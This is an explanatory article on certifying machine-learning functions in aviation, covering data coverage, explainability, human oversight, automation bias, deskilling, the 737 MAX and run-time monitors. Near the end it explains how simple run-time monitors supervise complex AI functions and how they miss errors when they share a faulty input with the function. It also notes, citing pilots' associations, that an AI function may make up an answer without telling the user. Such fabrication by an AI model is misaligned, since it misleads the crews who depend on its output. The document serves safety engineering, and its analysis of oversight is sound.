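### The operational domain instead of traced requirements

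A learned function has no written rules to trace, so the reviewer checks whether the data cover the *operational domain*, the declared conditions under which the system is designed to work. The operational domain of a runway detector might include daylight, at least five kilometres of visibility, and paved runways between 30 and 60 metres wide.

EASA distinguishes the operational domain of the whole system from the more detailed *operational design domain* of the part that contains the model. "Daylight" is clear enough for a pilot, but the developer needs ranges for the height of the sun, image brightness and glare. These ranges determine which images to collect and let the system detect in service when it has left the conditions it was designed for.

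The amount of data needed to cover the domain grows quickly with the number of conditions. Suppose a developer divides five conditions, such as visibility and camera angle, into five bands each. That gives 3,125 combinations, and 100 images of each would come to 312,500. Ten conditions would give almost 10 million combinations and require nearly a billion images. EASA lets applicants take account of conditions that depend on each other, which reduces the total by excluding unrealistic combinations such as fresh snow at 35 degrees.

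Covering the domain only partly substitutes for tracing. A traced requirement shows why the software behaves as it does, whereas domain coverage shows only that the developer has tried it under similar conditions. The domain also includes only the conditions somebody thought of, so a runway with fresh tar repairs could satisfy every declared limit and still cause the detector to make errors.

ADIMA illustrates the difference between following the process and having a sound argument. Luettig and colleagues report that they met key objectives under EASA's approach. They then applied the Overarching Properties, a framework supported by the FAA that requires an applicant to argue for three things:

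- *intent*: the specified behaviour is what people actually want
- *correctness*: the system does what the specification requires
- *innocuity*: anything in the system that no requirement calls for does no unacceptable harm

Building this argument exposed several "defeaters", or reasons why a conclusion might not hold. Innocuity, which means that any part of an implementation that serves no requirement has no unacceptable effect, is especially hard to show for learned functions. Reviewers can look for such parts in conventional code, but they can't isolate them in a neural network. EASA's process and the Overarching Properties work well together because a process helps prevent errors and an argument helps find gaps in the process.

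### What MLEAP found

The MLEAP consortium tested methods for the hardest parts of learning assurance on three applications: transcribing air traffic control speech, detecting damage in images of aircraft, and reproducing the ACAS Xu tables. Its findings on data, generalisation and robustness are encouraging for small models but much less so for large ones.

The consortium drew on more than 80 references and identified over fifteen factors that affect whether a data set is complete and representative. None of the tools it tested could isolate even some of those factors, and all of them needed expert interpretation. The methods it tried on speech data gave no helpful results, so showing that a radio monitor's data covers enough accents remains difficult.

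To measure objectively whether a data set is representative, a developer would have to know exactly how often each situation occurs in reality, but the data set is often the best source of that information. A fully representative data set would also contain too few emergencies to cover such rare cases well, so developers have to include more of them than normal operations produce.

The consortium calculated *generalisation bounds*, which are mathematical limits on how much worse a model may perform on new data than on the data used to develop it. If a model has an error rate of 2% and the bound is one percentage point, the developer can expect an error rate of no more than 3% in service, provided the data are representative. A bound of 200 percentage points would be useless, because no error rate can exceed 100%. The consortium obtained precise bounds for networks of moderate size but inconclusive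 ones for deep neural networks, which image functions generally use.

The consortium could prove mostly local robustness properties, with some wider proofs for models with few inputs. It recommends combining formal proofs with statistical tests and trials in realistic conditions. This is good advice, but all three methods can miss the same problem. If a developer has never thought of fresh tar repairs, those repairs may be missing from the data, the proofs and the trials.

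The consortium also warned against relying on a single accuracy figure. It set a target of 95% for damage detection, but asked how the errors in the other 5% are distributed. An airline may be able to accept errors scattered among small scratches, but not errors that include most lightning strikes.

Airbus Protect, a subsidiary of the aircraft manufacturer, led the technical work with LNE, France's national testing laboratory, and Numalis, which sells formal verification software. The companies have an interest in showing that approval is possible, so their admissions about the methods' limits deserve more weight than their optimism. In September 2026, EASA still described the project's topics as central to making AI assurance workable.

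### Explanations for engineers and investigators

If nobody can test or prove everything, it helps to know how a model reaches its results. EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how those results are produced, with suitable detail and timing. Suitable detail and timing depend on the person. EASA distinguishes *development and post-operational explainability*, for engineers, authorities, maintenance staff and investigators, from *operational explainability*, for end users.

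These needs differ widely for the tool that recommended the wrong climb. An engineer might use a feature-importance method, which estimates how strongly each input affects the output. If air temperature hardly affected the tool's predictions across 50,000 past flights, the engineer could reasonably suspect that it overestimates climbs on warm days. An investigator could rerun the recorded prediction with a lower temperature to see whether it changes. Both can spend days on this work.

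The controller has a few seconds and can't use a ranking of inputs. A more useful display would show that the tool assumes a climb of 1,800 feet per minute while the aircraft is climbing at 1,100. This reveals very little about the model, but the controller can check it against the radar.

An engineering explanation such as a feature-importance score simplifies the model, and it can hide effects that appear only when conditions combine, such as a heavy aircraft on a warm day. The score is useful for finding faults, but it is weak evidence that the model has none.

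Reinforcement learning makes explanation harder because there is no labelled right answer to compare an action with. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study on Project Bluebird, makes explainability the agent's main assurance goal. The project brings together the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, which runs en-route air traffic control in the UK. Its agent learned to manage aircraft in a digital replica of London's area control centre that draws on more than 20 million flights. Such an agent may turn an aircraft now to avoid a problem several minutes later, so a controller would need to see the expected problem as well as the turn.

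### Whether explanations help the end user

EASA's purposes for operational explainability include helping end users anticipate and understand the system and building their trust in it. But a good explanation should sometimes reduce trust. The climb display, for example, is most valuable when it leads the controller to reject the recommendation.

Explanations do not reliably have that effect. Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), using tasks such as judging whether product reviews were positive and answering law-school admission questions. Participants worked with an AI system about as accurate as they were. Adding explanations did not make the human and the AI more accurate together, but it did make participants more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

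Those participants were not pilots or controllers. An experienced professional may notice a bad reason more quickly, but may also have less time to read it. The study is therefore grounds for caution in how explanations are evaluated in aviation, but it does not measure how controllers would behave.

A useful trial of explanations has to include wrong recommendations and count how many of them controllers catch, rather than measure overall acceptance, which can rise even as more errors get through. Suppose a conflict-resolution tool produces 1,000 solutions, of which 50 are wrong. Without explanations, controllers accept 90% of the good solutions and 60% of the wrong ones, so 30 errors get through. With explanations, they accept 94% and 80%. The number of accepted solutions rises from 885 to 933, which a manufacturer could present as a success, but 40 errors now get through.

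A trial of AI explanations also has to separate understanding from familiarity, since controllers may accept a solution because it resembles what they would have done. In simulations with air traffic controllers, MAHALO, a European research project that ended in 2022, varied how closely the advice matched the controller's own way of solving conflicts and how much of the reasoning the display showed. If a trial changed only the display, researchers could attribute agreement to the explanation when it came from the advice itself.

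## What a person needs in order to oversee an AI function

*Human oversight* is a person's ability to follow what an AI function does in operation and to correct, override or stop it. It requires information about what the function is doing and when it may be wrong, time to use that information, authority to refuse or reverse the result, and the skill to do the task another way. A person who lacks any one of these is formally responsible for the function but cannot fully oversee it. For example, a controller who is supposed to catch a wrong climb recommendation needs all four, not just a good explanation of the recommendation.

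### What the AI Act and EASA ask for

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the person in charge must be able to do:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, known as *automation bias*
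- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state

This list covers information and authority well but omits time, which a person needs to oversee a system "effectively". The stop button suits a factory robot better than an aircraft, which cannot halt in the air. Stopping a function in flight immediately hands its task to the pilot, which is safe only if the pilot is ready to take over.

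According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. But that article is outside the part of the AI Act that the Commission must take into account for aviation, so aviation law will have to set its own skill requirements, building on the licences and regular training that pilots and controllers already need.

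The AI Act relies on providers to make people aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 legal article, argues that this neglects design and working conditions as causes. That seems right, because a manufacturer could warn about over-reliance in the manual and still supply a display that gives a busy crew nothing to check the AI's recommendations against.

EASA's existing rules are stricter for cockpits than for control rooms. Its certification specification CS 25.1302 requires the flight deck of a large aeroplane to help crews avoid and manage errors. In Issue 02, EASA treats this as a valid starting point for Level 1 functions and a basis for further requirements at Level 2. Controllers have no equivalent, because EU rules on air traffic management do not require human-factors work in equipment design. A safety assessment of a new tool has to consider its effect on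 people only from a safety perspective.

Under Issue 02, applicants must decide when an explanation should appear, taking account of how urgent the situation is. They must also warn end users of unsafe operating conditions early enough for them to act. At Level 2A, the system's feedback must give the end user an opportunity to double-check or veto any decision or action. EASA went further in its September 2026 paper. It wrote that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggested that authorities ask whether the expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

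A person can be formally in charge and lack any one of the four conditions:

| Missing condition | Example |
|---|---|
| Information | An engineer signs off an aircraft's structure after an AI inspection that shows only a green light |
| Time | A pilot can override an automatic manoeuvre, but takes six seconds to see that it is wrong and has three |
| Authority | A controller can reject a recommendation, but the employer marks every rejection as an avoidable delay |
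| Skill | A crew planner can cancel an AI-built roster, but nobody in the office can still build one by hand |

More of one condition can sometimes make up for less of another. An experienced pilot, for example, recognises a problem faster and so needs less time. But this has limits, and skill does not help an engineer who has never seen the inspection images.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The best-documented failure to meet these conditions involved conventional software. The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added a function called MCAS that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March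 2019, that sensor gave a false high reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Before the first crash, pilots had been told almost nothing about MCAS. Boeing left it out of the flight crew manual with the FAA's agreement, and pilots moving from the previous 737 needed only a short computer course. They had a procedure for a *runaway stabiliser*, which ends with using two switches to cut electrical power to the stabiliser's motor. Boeing expected pilots to recognise the symptoms and follow the procedure without knowing the cause.

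That expectation depended on how fast they would react. The final report of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) quotes an internal Boeing document that put the typical reaction time at about 4 seconds and found that a reaction slower than 10 seconds could be catastrophic. A Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to react in a simulator in 2012.

MCAS took a little over 9 seconds to move the stabiliser by its full 2.5 degrees. A pilot could interrupt it with the trim switch on the control column, but it could start again 5 seconds after the pilot released the switch. Because the movement stopped and restarted, it did not look much like the continuous runaway pilots had practised. On earlier 737s, pulling the column back also stopped the stabiliser from trimming nose-down. Boeing had disabled that feature while MCAS was active, because it would have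 prevented MCAS from working.

In September 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) explained why the assumed pilot reactions were unrealistic. Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but had not reproduced the sensor failure that would cause the movement in service. The sensor's false reading also set off a stall warning that shook the control column and produced alerts about airspeed and altitude. The Lion Air crew therefore had to deal with several apparent problems at once, with no alert for the most important one.

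Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors, including the assumptions about pilots, the reliance on one sensor, the missing guidance, poor maintenance and poor coordination between the two pilots. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who trimmed against it less strongly.

A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, they used the cut-out switches and landed safely, which shows that a crew could control the aircraft without knowing about MCAS. But an authority should not rely on a safeguard that works when a third pilot happens to be on board.

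The Ethiopian crew had more information, because Boeing and the FAA had by then told pilots about the risk and the procedure. They used the cut-out switches, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual trim wheel, and when they restored electrical power, MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopia's investigators blamed MCAS, while the NTSB and its French counterpart objected that the investigators had paid too little attention to the crew, who left the engines near take-off thrust. Both views are compatible with the four conditions, because the crew had the information but could no longer act on it at that speed.

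Before the Boeing 737 MAX flew again in the United States, the FAA required simulator training and changes to the software. MCAS now compares two sensors, acts only once each time the aircraft's angle of attack becomes too high, and cannot move the stabiliser further than a pilot can counter with the control column. The software changes matter more than the training because they reduce what a pilot has to do in a few seconds.

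MCAS was also simple enough for an engineer to explain in a paragraph. A learned function may not follow a rule that anyone can write down, so an applicant cannot assume that a full description of it would help pilots perform better.

### Seconds near the ground

The go-around assistant in EASA's survey shows how the time available can limit a person's ability to override an AI function. As Berlenga describes it, the assistant continuously estimates the probability that the crew will have to abandon the landing. When the estimate is about to reach a threshold, it sounds a warning and starts the go-around. Berlenga gives no heights or reaction times, so the figures below are illustrative.

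An airliner approaching at 140 knots on a normal three-degree path descends at about 12 feet per second. From 200 feet, it reaches the runway in about 17 seconds. If the assistant starts a go-around at that point and the aircraft accelerates upwards at a steady 5 feet per second squared, its height above the original path after *t* seconds is

½ × 5 × t² = 2.5t² feet

A pilot who thinks the go-around is a mistake might use the time like this:

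| Seconds | Pilot | Height above the landing path | Vertical speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warning sounds | 0 ft | 12 ft/s down |
| 1 | Recognises the warning | 3 ft | 7 ft/s down |
| 3 | Looks for the reason | 23 ft | 3 ft/s up |
| 5 | Decides it was wrong | 63 ft | 13 ft/s up |
| 6 | Overrides | 90 ft | 18 ft/s up |

After 6 seconds, the aircraft is at 218 feet and climbing, with under 11 seconds left before it would have reached the runway. To land at the same spot, it would have to descend at more than 1,200 feet per minute on average. Airlines commonly tell crews to abandon an approach if the descent rate exceeds 1,000. The override gives the pilot control, but by then it is too late to continue the landing. To still land, the pilot would have to use the override in the first second or two, before having any chance to find out why the system intervened.

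The designer could instead sound the warning six seconds before the manoeuvre, to give the pilot time to veto it. If the warning sounded at 200 feet, the go-around would start at 128 feet, which is still comfortable. If it sounded at 100 feet, the go-around would start at 28 feet, about where the pilot begins to raise the nose for touchdown, and a crew that needed the go-around would have lost most of its margin.

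EASA's guidance states that a system should inform the crew before it takes an action that affects the flight, such as lowering the landing gear, partly to avoid startling them. But it also states that a real-time explanation has no benefit in a time-critical situation. The Level 2A opportunity to "double check or veto" is straightforward to provide for landing gear, but for a go-around at 100 feet an applicant could offer it only in the sense that the pilot may take over afterwards.

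A better arrangement would show the crew the estimate the assistant already calculates. At 1,000 feet, the aircraft is more than 80 seconds from the runway, so if the crew saw the estimate rising, they would have time to find the cause and decide for themselves what to do. They could go around, or disarm the assistant in advance if landing is urgent, for example because there is smoke in the cabin. The display would not help with a sudden event, such as a vehicle entering the runway.

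There is a good case for letting the assistant act first in those final seconds. In its go-around project, completed in 2017, the independent Flight Safety Foundation found that crews abandon only about 3% of unstable approaches, although airline policy requires them to abandon all. An unnecessary go-around is usually safer than a bad landing, but the Foundation also reported a potentially hazardous outcome in about one go-around in ten. A crew that did not choose the manoeuvre may handle it worse than one that did.

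### Over-reliance and weak monitoring

People often fail to notice an automated system's errors even when they have the information and time to do so. In *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998), 25 airline pilots flew a simulator in which the automation sometimes failed without an alert. They missed a little over half of those failures. When a false engine-fire message appeared without the usual supporting signs, almost all the pilots who saw it shut the engine down, although they had said that such a message alone would not justify doing so. Some later remembered supporting signs that had not been there.

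More encouragingly, pilots who felt personally accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to check it and made fewer errors. This supports giving the end user a clear duty to check, provided the employer also supplies the means to do it.

Air traffic controllers have the same difficulty. In a simulation, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced controllers an aid that flagged conflicts between aircraft. When the aid was reliable, it improved their performance and lowered their workload. But when it missed a conflict, they were less likely to detect that conflict than controllers who had no aid. An average improvement can therefore hide worse performance in the cases where the aid fails and oversight matters.

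Rare errors make it harder to stay attentive. If a tool is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations and a controller receives 100 a shift, the controller will see a wrong one about once every ten shifts. In the other nine, careful checking finds no errors, and the controller's attention goes elsewhere. Casner and Schooler (2014), in *Thoughts in Flight*, asked 18 airline pilots what they were thinking about during simulated arrivals. More automation gave the pilots more opportunity to think ahead about the flight, but when everything was going to plan, they also thought more about unrelated things.

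Trials of AI advice with working pilots and controllers are still scarce. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) tested two kinds of support with 32 professional pilots who had to decide whether and where to divert. One recommended an airport, and the other drew attention to relevant information throughout the flight, before a decision was needed. This continuous support helped pilots think beyond the system's limits, and they decided faster when they had both kinds. Continuous support seems a promising way to reduce over-reliance, because pilots have a view of the situation before the recommendation arrives.

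The clearest recent numbers on professionals following bad AI advice come from medicine. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Even among the most experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% when the suggestion was correct to 46% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, it fell further, from 80% to 20%.

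In a 2025 preprint, Qazi and colleagues gave diagnostic advice from a large language model to 44 doctors who had each completed 20 hours of AI training. Doctors whose advice contained deliberate errors in half the cases scored 73%, compared with 85% for those given error-free advice. Awareness training of the kind Article 14 implies did not remove the bias. Unlike a doctor reading a case description, a pilot usually has a colleague and independent instruments to compare with, so the studies cannot predict error rates in a cockpit. Even so, they show that an applicant cannot safely assume trained professionals will catch a wrong recommendation, and should have to measure how often they do.

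### What happens to skills that people stop using

*Deskilling* is the gradual loss of the ability to catch errors, which an over-reliant person still has but doesn't use. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning skills were mostly intact, even among those who rarely practised them. The pilots had much more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising that an instrument had failed.

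Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) found a less reassuring result for hand-flying. When 126 airline pilots flew an approach by hand using only basic instrument indications, their precision depended more on recent practice than on total experience. The two results need not conflict, because a pilot can fly adequately and still be less precise than a colleague who has practised more recently.

Casner and colleagues' finding is the more worrying one for AI functions, which mostly take over mental work. Controllers are particularly exposed because they have no aircraft to fly by hand. If the AI fails, they must rely entirely on their ability to picture the traffic and foresee conflicts.

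Evidence that AI itself causes skill loss is new and again comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopy at four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI tool to highlight possible growths. In examinations done without the tool, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study did not assign patients at random, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. But the fall appeared within a few months among experienced doctors, much faster than most people would expect a skill to fade.

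Skill loss matters for approval because a safety assessment often counts on the person as the fallback. Boeing classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", well below "catastrophic", on the assumption that the crew would deal with it. Take an AI function that fails once in 100,000 hours, with a crew that fails to recover from one such failure in 1,000. Together they produce an accident once in 100 million hours. If the crew's skills decline until they fail to recover one time in 50, the accident rate becomes

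1/100,000 × 1/50 = 1 in 5 million hours

That is 20 times as high, although nobody has changed the software and its own reliability figures look as good as ever. An authority that monitors only the AI function would miss the increase.

Making the function more reliable does not necessarily reduce accidents. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that the more reliable a system is, the less practice its operator gets at handling failures, which tend to happen in difficult situations. If halving the failure rate also doubles the chance that the crew cannot recover from a failure, the accident rate stays the same.

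### Remedies, and how far they work

Regular manual practice is the remedy, and the FAA has encouraged airlines since 2013 to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. The practice has to exercise the skill that is fading. A pilot who flies by hand while following a map and computer guidance practises the hand movements but not the navigation, and Casner and colleagues found that pilots lost their navigation skills. A controller should likewise practise finding and solving conflicts with the recommendations switched off.

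If an AI tool allows one controller to handle 24 aircraft and an unaided controller can manage only 14, controllers can practise without the tool on live traffic only in quiet periods, which teaches them little about a failure in heavy traffic. Simulators can reproduce heavy traffic, but training in them will not enable a controller to handle 24 aircraft unaided. The fallback therefore also has to include a way of reducing traffic quickly, such as holding departures on the ground, and the provider must test whether this can be done in the time available.

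Employers can use competence checks to find out whether skills have faded, provided that people cannot rehearse the answers. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2013) tested 18 airline pilots on events from their regular training, such as an engine failure on take-off. The pilots responded well when the events came in the familiar form, but much less consistently when they came unexpectedly. Landman and colleagues (2018) found in a study of 20 pilots that unpredictable, varied training prepared pilots better for a new surprise than the same exercises in a predictable order. Airlines could adopt this kind of training at modest cost, although grading every pilot against the same standard would be harder.

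Training should also cover the AI function's typical mistakes. Bahner and colleagues (2008) had 24 participants run a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some experienced the aid's failures during training, while the rest only heard that it could fail. Those who had experienced failures checked its later advice more thoroughly, but still not thoroughly enough. This result is more encouraging than that of the doctors' AI course, and it fits the idea that people learn to distrust a system when it misleads them.

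Airport security has a way to measure attention during ordinary work. Screening machines sometimes add an image of a weapon to the scan of a real bag and record whether the screener notices it. A maintenance company could similarly mix images of known damage into the ones an inspector reviews with an AI tool. If inspectors catch 19 out of 20 planted cracks in January and 14 in June, the company has early warning of a problem. Planting false conflicts in live air traffic would be irresponsible, so control centres and airlines have to use simulators, where people know they are being tested.

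These remedies help with skill and partly with over-reliance, but the designer has to deal with the shortage of time near the ground.

### Whether a person must always decide

Because of these problems, the pilots' associations ECA and IFALPA want an AI system to present options to the pilot, "never a fixed outcome", and to show its level of confidence and how it selected them. Under the proposal in their joint paper, the pilot would choose one option or none and start any action. ECA told Halldale that human operators must remain "the sole decision-making authority", which would rule out the go-around assistant.

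The associations have good reasons for this position. Choosing among options keeps a person's judgement in practice. Nothing happens until the pilot chooses, so the pilot does not have to detect and reverse a mistake within seconds. People can also respond to situations that developers did not foresee, whereas an AI function may stop giving answers at the edge of its operational domain or, the associations warn, make up an answer without telling the user. The argument that people should be held responsible only for what they can control also supports the associations' position.

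Their second demand is a ban on *black boxes*, systems whose inputs, processing and decisions nobody can understand or trace. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) supports part of the argument, saying that no amount of theoretical training will let pilots understand how such a system reaches its answers unless it has an additional layer of explanation. A pilot who cannot understand the reasons for the advice can only accept it on trust or reject it.

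Requiring an AI to offer options protects less against over-reliance than it seems to, because people with sole authority to decide may still give the decision little thought. The radiologists and doctors described above all made the final decision themselves, and the AI still led them into errors. A tired crew can pick the first option on a list as automatically as it accepts a single recommendation.

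Existing systems also show that crews can safely follow a command they have had no time to evaluate. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, TCAS, which issues a single command, called a *resolution advisory*, such as "climb" or "descend" when another aircraft comes too close. The advisory typically arrives 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest, and the system's designers assume that the pilot responds within 5 seconds. Some Airbus aircraft can fly the manoeuvre automatically.

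Following human judgement instead of TCAS has had fatal results. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, TCAS told one aircraft to climb and the other to descend. A controller, unaware of this, had told the first aircraft to descend, and its crew obeyed him. The other crew followed TCAS and also descended. The collision killed 71 people. ICAO afterwards made clear that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with the controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

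The associations can reply that TCAS does one narrow job with a few simple commands, which pilots practise regularly. Its logic is published, and engineers can trace why it issued a particular advisory. The pilot normally flies the manoeuvre and can refuse if it would be dangerous. TCAS is also a last resort after other protection has failed, so following it is almost always better than hesitating. An AI function that recommends routes, fuel and diversions has none of these features, so the success of TCAS does not justify obeying the AI function in the same way.

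This is a good answer for most decisions. A crew considering a diversion usually has several minutes, so the associations' rule has few drawbacks and keeps the crew thinking. Their claim is too strong when they apply it to every AI function. TCAS is acceptable because its task is narrow, it has been thoroughly tested and delay is dangerous, and all three could in principle be true of a learned function. ECA itself limited its warning to "the current level of technological maturity", so its position could change.

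The associations' black-box objection is reasonable if it means that somebody must be able to trace and test the system, and that pilots must know what it will do and when it may fail. Boeing's pilots had a right to expect this of MCAS. If the objection means that pilots must understand each decision, the associations would also have to reject systems like ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. ACAS X selects advisories from a table that a computer calculated. Nobody wrote a rule for each entry, and no pilot could reconstruct the reasoning in flight, but engineers can inspect the table, reproduce every advisory and test it.

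## How complexity is weighed against oversight

A short argument connects the complexity of an AI function to people's ability to oversee it:

1. An AI function may hold authority only where somebody accountable can catch its errors before they do harm.
2. Greater complexity makes errors harder to catch.
3. The complexity of an AI function with authority must therefore stay within what people can check.

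This is a sensible default, but it would be a poor rule to apply in every case. Some complex functions give answers that a person can check in seconds, and engineers can sometimes catch errors before a system enters service that no pilot could catch in flight. An authority has to limit the harm from errors that nobody catches, and complexity is only one of the things that affect that harm.

### Who has to catch the error, and when

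Requiring oversight to come only from the end user, and only in real time, would rule out equipment that airlines already use safely. Crews have no time to evaluate a TCAS command, but they follow it because engineers traced and tested its logic beforehand. The designer and the authority answer for those checks. Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, took a similar position on an early concept paper. Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility* quotes him as calling "full oversight of the design phase" mandatory at every AI level, including the one at which nobody can override the system.

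Checks made before a system enters service can replace checks in flight only for the situations they cover. The ACAS Xu proofs held for every input in a defined region, but a runway detector that passed its tests may still fail on a runway unlike any in the test images. A person or another system must catch that error in flight, or the aircraft must avoid such runways.

It is reasonable to ask for more evidence about an AI model than about one pilot, partly because pilots differ from one another and copies of a model do not. If each of 1,000 pilots has a one in 1,000 chance of misreading an unusual runway marking, about one of them will misread it. If 1,000 aircraft carry the same version of a model that misreads the marking, they may all make the mistake in the same week. A second copy of the model will also repeat an error that a second pilot would likely question. These differences don't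 justify asking for a full account of the model's inner workings, since examiners can't inspect how pilots think either and judge them by watching them fly.

### Complex functions with checkable answers

Finding a good answer can be much harder than checking one. Suppose a controller has ten aircraft and can tell each to climb, descend, turn left, turn right or carry on. That gives 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, possible plans. An AI function may search them in a way nobody can follow, but conventional software can check the plan it proposes by comparing the predicted paths of just 45 pairs of aircraft.

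In the wrong climb incident, the recommendation would have been sound if the aircraft had climbed as predicted. The prediction was wrong, but nobody could check it until the aircraft had started to climb. People can easily verify an output when they can compare it with something they already know, such as a photograph or a written limit, but an output about the future is hard to verify.

Simple functions such as MCAS can also produce errors that are hard to catch. Complexity therefore tends to weaken oversight without determining it. A rough formula shows what else matters:

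expected harm = error rate × share of errors nobody catches × harm per uncaught error

If a function errs once in 1,000 uses and people catch 90% of its errors, as many errors get through as with an unchecked function that errs once in 10,000 uses. Complexity matters most because it makes the error rate harder to know. Engineers may know the rate fairly well for a simple function, but for a complex one they may know only that it is below the limit their tests could show. Using the formula honestly means entering that limit rather than the applicant's best estimate.

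### The cost of refusing

Refusing a complex function can also lead to deaths. EASA told the Asia-Pacific aviation directors that some AI applications bring safety improvements that conventional methods could not achieve. Suppose a fleet of small helicopters has three fatal accidents a year because pilots lose sight of the ground in cloud. A machine-learning assistant would prevent two of them each year and cause one new accident every five years. If the authority waited five years for better ways to verify the assistant, it would avoid the one new accident, but ten accidents that the assistant would have prevented would still happen.

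An authority rarely has such figures. The applicant estimates the benefit from accidents that investigators have studied, but has to estimate the harm from failures that may not have happened yet. The authority should also compare the learned assistant with the best simpler alternative. If a conventional stabiliser would prevent 1.5 accidents a year, the assistant's advantage shrinks from 1.8 to 0.3 accidents a year, and doubts about its error rate could easily outweigh that.

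The argument still deserves weight because authorities have a reason to be too cautious. Investigators, courts and journalists will ask who approved a system that killed somebody, but hardly anyone asks about deaths that an earlier approval would have prevented. An authority that has to record the risks of both approval and delay is less likely to overlook these deaths.

### What an applicant can change

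An applicant whose function is too complex to oversee can simplify it. For example, a tool that estimates climb rate could take the rate from the conventional performance table and let a learned model adjust it by no more than 20%, so that the largest possible difference from the table is known. But simplifying a function can make it less accurate. If the table gives 1,800 feet per minute and a heavy aircraft manages only 1,100, the restricted tool cannot go below 1,440 and will still overestimate the climb rate.

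Another option is to narrow the operational domain, for example by using a runway detector only in daylight at ten surveyed airports. The developer can then test the detector much more thoroughly, but the function has to detect when it is leaving the domain, and the crew has to be ready at that moment.

The applicant can also use the function for a less critical task. A detector that highlights the runway on a display can do less direct damage than one that steers the aircraft towards it, but it can still cause harm because people sometimes follow bad advice.

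A higher assurance level requires more rigorous development and more independent checking. This helps only where engineers know what the extra work should be, and they have not yet agreed on that for learned functions at the highest levels.

A person can verify every output of the AI, or simpler software can monitor the AI and take over from it. Human verification takes staff time and can cancel the savings expected from the AI, so manufacturers have good reason to prefer software monitors.

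### Simple monitors over complex functions

A *run-time monitor* checks a complex function while it operates and switches to a backup if the function breaks a rule. The standards organisation ASTM International has published a practice, F3269, for limiting complex aircraft functions in this way. The complex function can remain hard to understand, as long as engineers can thoroughly verify the monitor, the switch and the backup.

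A monitor that checks only the separation rule could have caught the wrong climb rate. Suppose the climbing aircraft is at 33,400 feet two minutes before the two aircraft are closest. The tool assumes a climb rate of 1,800 feet per minute, so it predicts that the aircraft will reach 37,000 feet by then. Under the separation rule, the aircraft must reach 36,000 feet, which requires 1,300 feet per minute, but radar shows only 1,100. The monitor withdraws the recommendation and alerts the controller. It has to repeat the calculation every few seconds because aircraft usually climb more slowly as the air gets thinner.

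A monitor can greatly reduce the number of unsafe outputs that get through if it fails independently of the function it checks. If the function gives an unsafe output once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of these, an unsafe output gets through once in 10 million hours. But if 1% of the unsafe outputs result from a faulty altitude reading that the monitor also uses, the monitor will miss all of those, and the rate rises to about once in 900,000 hours. MCAS relied on one sensor, and a monitor using the same sensor would not have helped.

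The backup must also be safe when the system switches to it. An aircraft at 1,000 feet can go around if its runway detector fails, but a monitor that rejects the detector just before touchdown may create a new emergency. Monitors also need a rule simple enough to write down. For a runway detector, a useful rule is that the detected runway must match its location in the airport database, but no similarly simple rule identifies every crack in an image.

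### How EASA scales its demands

The evidence EASA requires depends on the function's criticality and its AI level. For aircraft, criticality determines the *development assurance level* (DAL). Air traffic management has a similar scale, the *software assurance level*. The failure rates below are the usual targets for large aeroplanes, and the last column shows EASA's initial position on machine learning.

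| DAL | Worst effect of a failure | Target per flight hour | Open to machine learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: usually the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | No |
| B | Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million | No |
| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin, or much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | Yes |
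| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000, as a guide | Yes |
| E | None | None | Yes |

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) reports that the cap was set because of limited operating experience and a lack of accepted assurance techniques. The cap also falls roughly where testing stops being practical. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft could demonstrate the DAL C target in 30 days but would need more than eight years to demonstrate the DAL B target.

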